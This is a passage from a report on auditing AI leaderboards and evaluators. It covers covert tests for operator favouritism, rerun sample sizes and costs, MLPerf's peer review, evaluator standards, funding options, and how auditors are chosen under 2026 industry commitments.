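### Audits without the operator's permission

Singh and colleagues audited Arena mostly from the outside, using its public records, a program that sent questions to anonymous models, and two identical models of their own. The methods were slow, but Arena couldn't choose what the researchers looked at or stop them from publishing.

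A similar audit could test for favouritism directly. Economists study discrimination by sending employers identical job applications under different names. In the same way, a developer that pays Arena and one that doesn't could each submit the same open-weight model for private testing and count the prompts that reach its own server. If one copy received 600 prompts and the other 400 over the same period, the difference would be more than six standard errors, too large to be due to chance. Detecting a small difference in the two copies' scores would take many more votes.

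This would be a real-world version of the name-swap test, but the two developers would have to hide the plan from Arena and might break its rules or their contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as the auditors follow established practice. That proposal concerns the safety of AI systems, so researchers who investigate a ranking site might need separate protection.

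Some evidence is available only inside the company. An auditor would need payment records to see when each developer became a customer, and the full vote database to see which votes Arena had discarded. Records of failed and repeated runs would show whether an operator had tried harder to fix low scores for some developers than for others. Staff messages might show why a rule changed when it did.

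### How many results an auditor has to rerun

Suppose an operator runs each model once on a 500-question test, and an auditor suspects that it gives its customers' models three extra points. The auditor randomly picks some models from customers and some from other developers, reruns each once, and subtracts the new score from the published one. If the suspicion is correct, the difference should average about three points more for customers' models than for the others.

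Both runs use the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't affect the gap. But a model may give different answers the second time. If this makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √2, or about 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor needs

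models in each group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation of the gap / advantage)²

If the standard deviation is 2 points and the advantage is 3, an auditor would need to rerun seven models in each group, or 14 altogether. The auditor would need a few more if the standard deviation had to be estimated from the same results.

The auditor may also be unable to reproduce the operator's setup exactly. The last column of the table includes added variation from differences in prompts, hosts and other settings, with an assumed standard deviation of 3 points.

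| Questions in the test | Total reruns, same settings | Total reruns, settings partly unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 | 68 |
| 500 | 14 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 36 |

A longer test greatly reduces the auditor's work when the settings are known, but helps much less when they are partly unknown. Fully disclosing the settings would therefore make audits much cheaper. Artificial Analysis paid $2,200 to run one model on Humanity's Last Exam. At that price, 14 reruns would cost about $31,000 and 46 would cost about $101,000.

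It is much harder to prove that the operator inflated one particular score. If the operator ran a model only once on the 500 questions, luck may have moved the published score by a point or two, and new runs cannot remove that uncertainty. Even an auditor with an unlimited budget would detect a score inflated by three points only about 56% of the time.

Random reruns can also miss occasional favours. If an operator inflated one result in twenty, a random sample of 14 would have about a 51% chance of including at least one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers, says in its report on third-party safety assessments that assessors more commonly repeat results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. For a leaderboard, this would mean rechecking models near first place, where a small favour matters most. An auditor could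 use a random sample to estimate the average bias and a targeted one to check the top ranks.

Neither sample would reveal bias in the choice of tasks or weights, because the auditor would repeat the operator's choices. The auditor also needs access to the same model, but the Forum warns that a nearly identical version and complete documentation are often hard to get.

### How competitors review MLPerf results

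The nonprofit consortium MLCommons already asks competitors to check one another's results. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, so most entrants are companies that make or sell hardware. The consortium's members include Nvidia, Intel and Google.

All entrants submit their results, code, logs and a system description by the same deadline. In the "closed" division, they have to use an equivalent model, so that the scores reflect the systems and not changes to the model. An "open" division allows more changes. Over the following weeks, entrants examine one another's submissions and file objections, and a committee of submitters rules on the objections. A company that has broken a rule may be able to correct its entry, move it to the open division or withdraw it. MLCommons then publishes the results together.

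MLCommons' rules for benchmarks that measure how fast systems run models allow up to two audits per round. An auditor examines one entry chosen at random, and the committee may pick another. The company must give the auditor two days of access to its hardware under a confidentiality agreement. For the training benchmarks, MLCommons drops the fastest and slowest of several runs and averages the others, so a company can't rely on one lucky run.

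Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the technology and have a reason to look for unfair advantages. Cohere's researchers had a similar reason when they studied Arena, but MLPerf gives every entrant the same opportunity to review the others and has a procedure for settling disputes. Review by competitors also costs the operator less than hiring experts to inspect every entry.

Entrants do much of the work. Their engineers have to prepare the code and documents, answer objections and read rivals' submissions, which is harder for a startup than for Nvidia. MLPerf also allows selective inclusion, because a company can choose to enter only the benchmarks on which it expects to do well and can withdraw a disappointing result before publication.

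AI model rankings would need a faster process than MLPerf's. MLPerf holds a round of each main benchmark about twice a year, and the leading AI model can change more than once between rounds. A leaderboard could publish a provisional score on launch day, let competitors inspect the settings and the public questions, and confirm the score a few weeks later. An outside reviewer would need to inspect the private questions, because showing them to rival developers would defeat their purpose.

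### Standards for evaluators

In July 2026, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union published the closest thing to an international standard for benchmark testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document, intended for third-party evaluators.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs; record the model version, host, settings and exact code version; calculate how many questions they need; and explain whether the model's safeguards were on. Its best practices also include preregistration, which here means reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before starting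 work with the model.

The Network also wants evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, that would leave between 40 and 59. With 50 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of 5.7 points, twice that of the full test. A leaderboard would do better to tune its prompts on questions from elsewhere.

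The Network also advises checking early results against developers' published scores and investigating large differences. This is a good way to find a faulty setup, but it could introduce bias if an evaluator applied it carelessly. An evaluator that looked harder for mistakes when its own score was lower than the developer's would correct more of the errors that lowered models' scores than of those that raised them.

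The document sets no rules about who may pay an evaluator, what access a developer must provide or who decides whether to publish. Its advice suits leaderboards built on question-and-answer tests, but it leaves out tests of agents, the design of new benchmarks and the interpretation of results. It therefore covers only part of the Artificial Analysis index and doesn't address Arena's votes. According to UK AISI, members also have not settled what evaluators should share or how flexible report templates should be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI safety institute and published by ISED, recommends stating what an evaluation is for and what kind of use it represents, which would especially help readers of national rankings.

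*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people wait before moving from a developer to an auditing job or vice versa. The more assurance an audit was meant to provide, the more confidential information auditors would get, including training records and interviews with staff. Developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and the public might see only a summary or redacted report.

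Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and they don't think the top two are feasible yet. The proposal covers the safety and security of leading developers, not public rankings, but leaderboards could easily adopt its idea that a finding should expire when the assumptions behind it stop being true. For example, a leaderboard could mark a score as out of date when the developer changes the tested service. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have relevant experience but might also benefit from more demand for audits.

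AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It mainly covers the relationship between an evaluator and the developer whose system is being evaluated. A ranking site that tests publicly available models may not need the developer's cooperation, but it would benefit from similar conditions when it tests models before release or sells private evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's report explicitly excludes general evaluations of model performance.

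Ranking sites can therefore choose which of these rules to follow. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with people in the field, reports that the same is largely true of other evaluators, who have no shared definition of independence or of a conflict of interest. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would start with accreditation, because clients can't tell which firms are qualified. Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs an evaluation startup, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible".

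### Who could pay for independent rankings

A site funded by subscriptions has a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to keep its best results behind a paywall, because people who don't subscribe can use public scores too. If it did, the public leaderboard would become less useful, and universities and small companies would lose the most.

With philanthropic funding, an evaluator can keep its results free and doesn't depend on fees that a developer could withdraw. But it can end up depending on a single donor, as Epoch AI largely does. Government funding avoids both kinds of dependence but can bring political pressure, which critics fear at the US government's evaluation centre.

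A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without each hiring its own evaluator. In Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie propose such a fund for safety assessments. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Large American companies pay about as much for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and replace those assigned to each company after a set period.

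Checking public rankings would take only a small part of this money. If six companies each paid $10 million, 5% of the total would be $3 million. That would cover more than 1,300 reruns at $2,200 each, though the fund would also have to pay staff.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. The Forum would be convenient because it already brings developers together, but those developers might then influence the rules about which assessors qualify. A small company or university group that makes models might reasonably want a say too. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes launch-day audits that would limit developers' influence by pooling their money with funds from governments and outside donors. An auditor would not depend on any one funder to survive, and developers would have no seats on its board.

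A fund with six equal, voluntary contributors would lose a sixth of its income if one withdrew over a bad result. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but whoever set it would gain some influence over the fund.

### Who chooses the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can shop around for a favorable one. Suppose a case is so borderline that each of three honest auditors has an independent 50% chance of approving it. If the company can consult all three before hiring one, it has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one who approves. Similarly, a developer can benefit from picking its best private score even if no voter cheats.

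SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House agreement on AI in September 2026. On 3 December, they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also said they would aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

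Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on audit quality.

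Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors that do worse work for less money. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance services, and the Federal News Network commentary also comes from an auditor. Established firms could gain from accreditation rules that keep newcomers out, but a company that chooses its own auditor can still look for a lenient one.

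Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for an auditor they like. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The US has a similar body for financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Alternatively, a pooled fund could assign auditors at random from an approved list. A company could object to an auditor over a real conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't keep rejecting auditors until it found one it liked.

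If a leaderboard operator such as Arena paid a firm to check whether it favoured its customers, the firm would have a conflict of interest, because Arena would be its customer. A fund or a group of universities could choose the auditor instead, and Arena could agree beforehand to let the auditor publish its findings without Arena's approval.

The six companies' safety auditors could also help answer questions about leaderboards, because developers hold records that ranking sites don't publish. These records might show how many versions a developer tested on Arena, which scores it kept private and whether test questions had entered its training data. The commitments announced in December don't include these checks. Auditors would need the developer's consent to add them, but not the leaderboard operator's.
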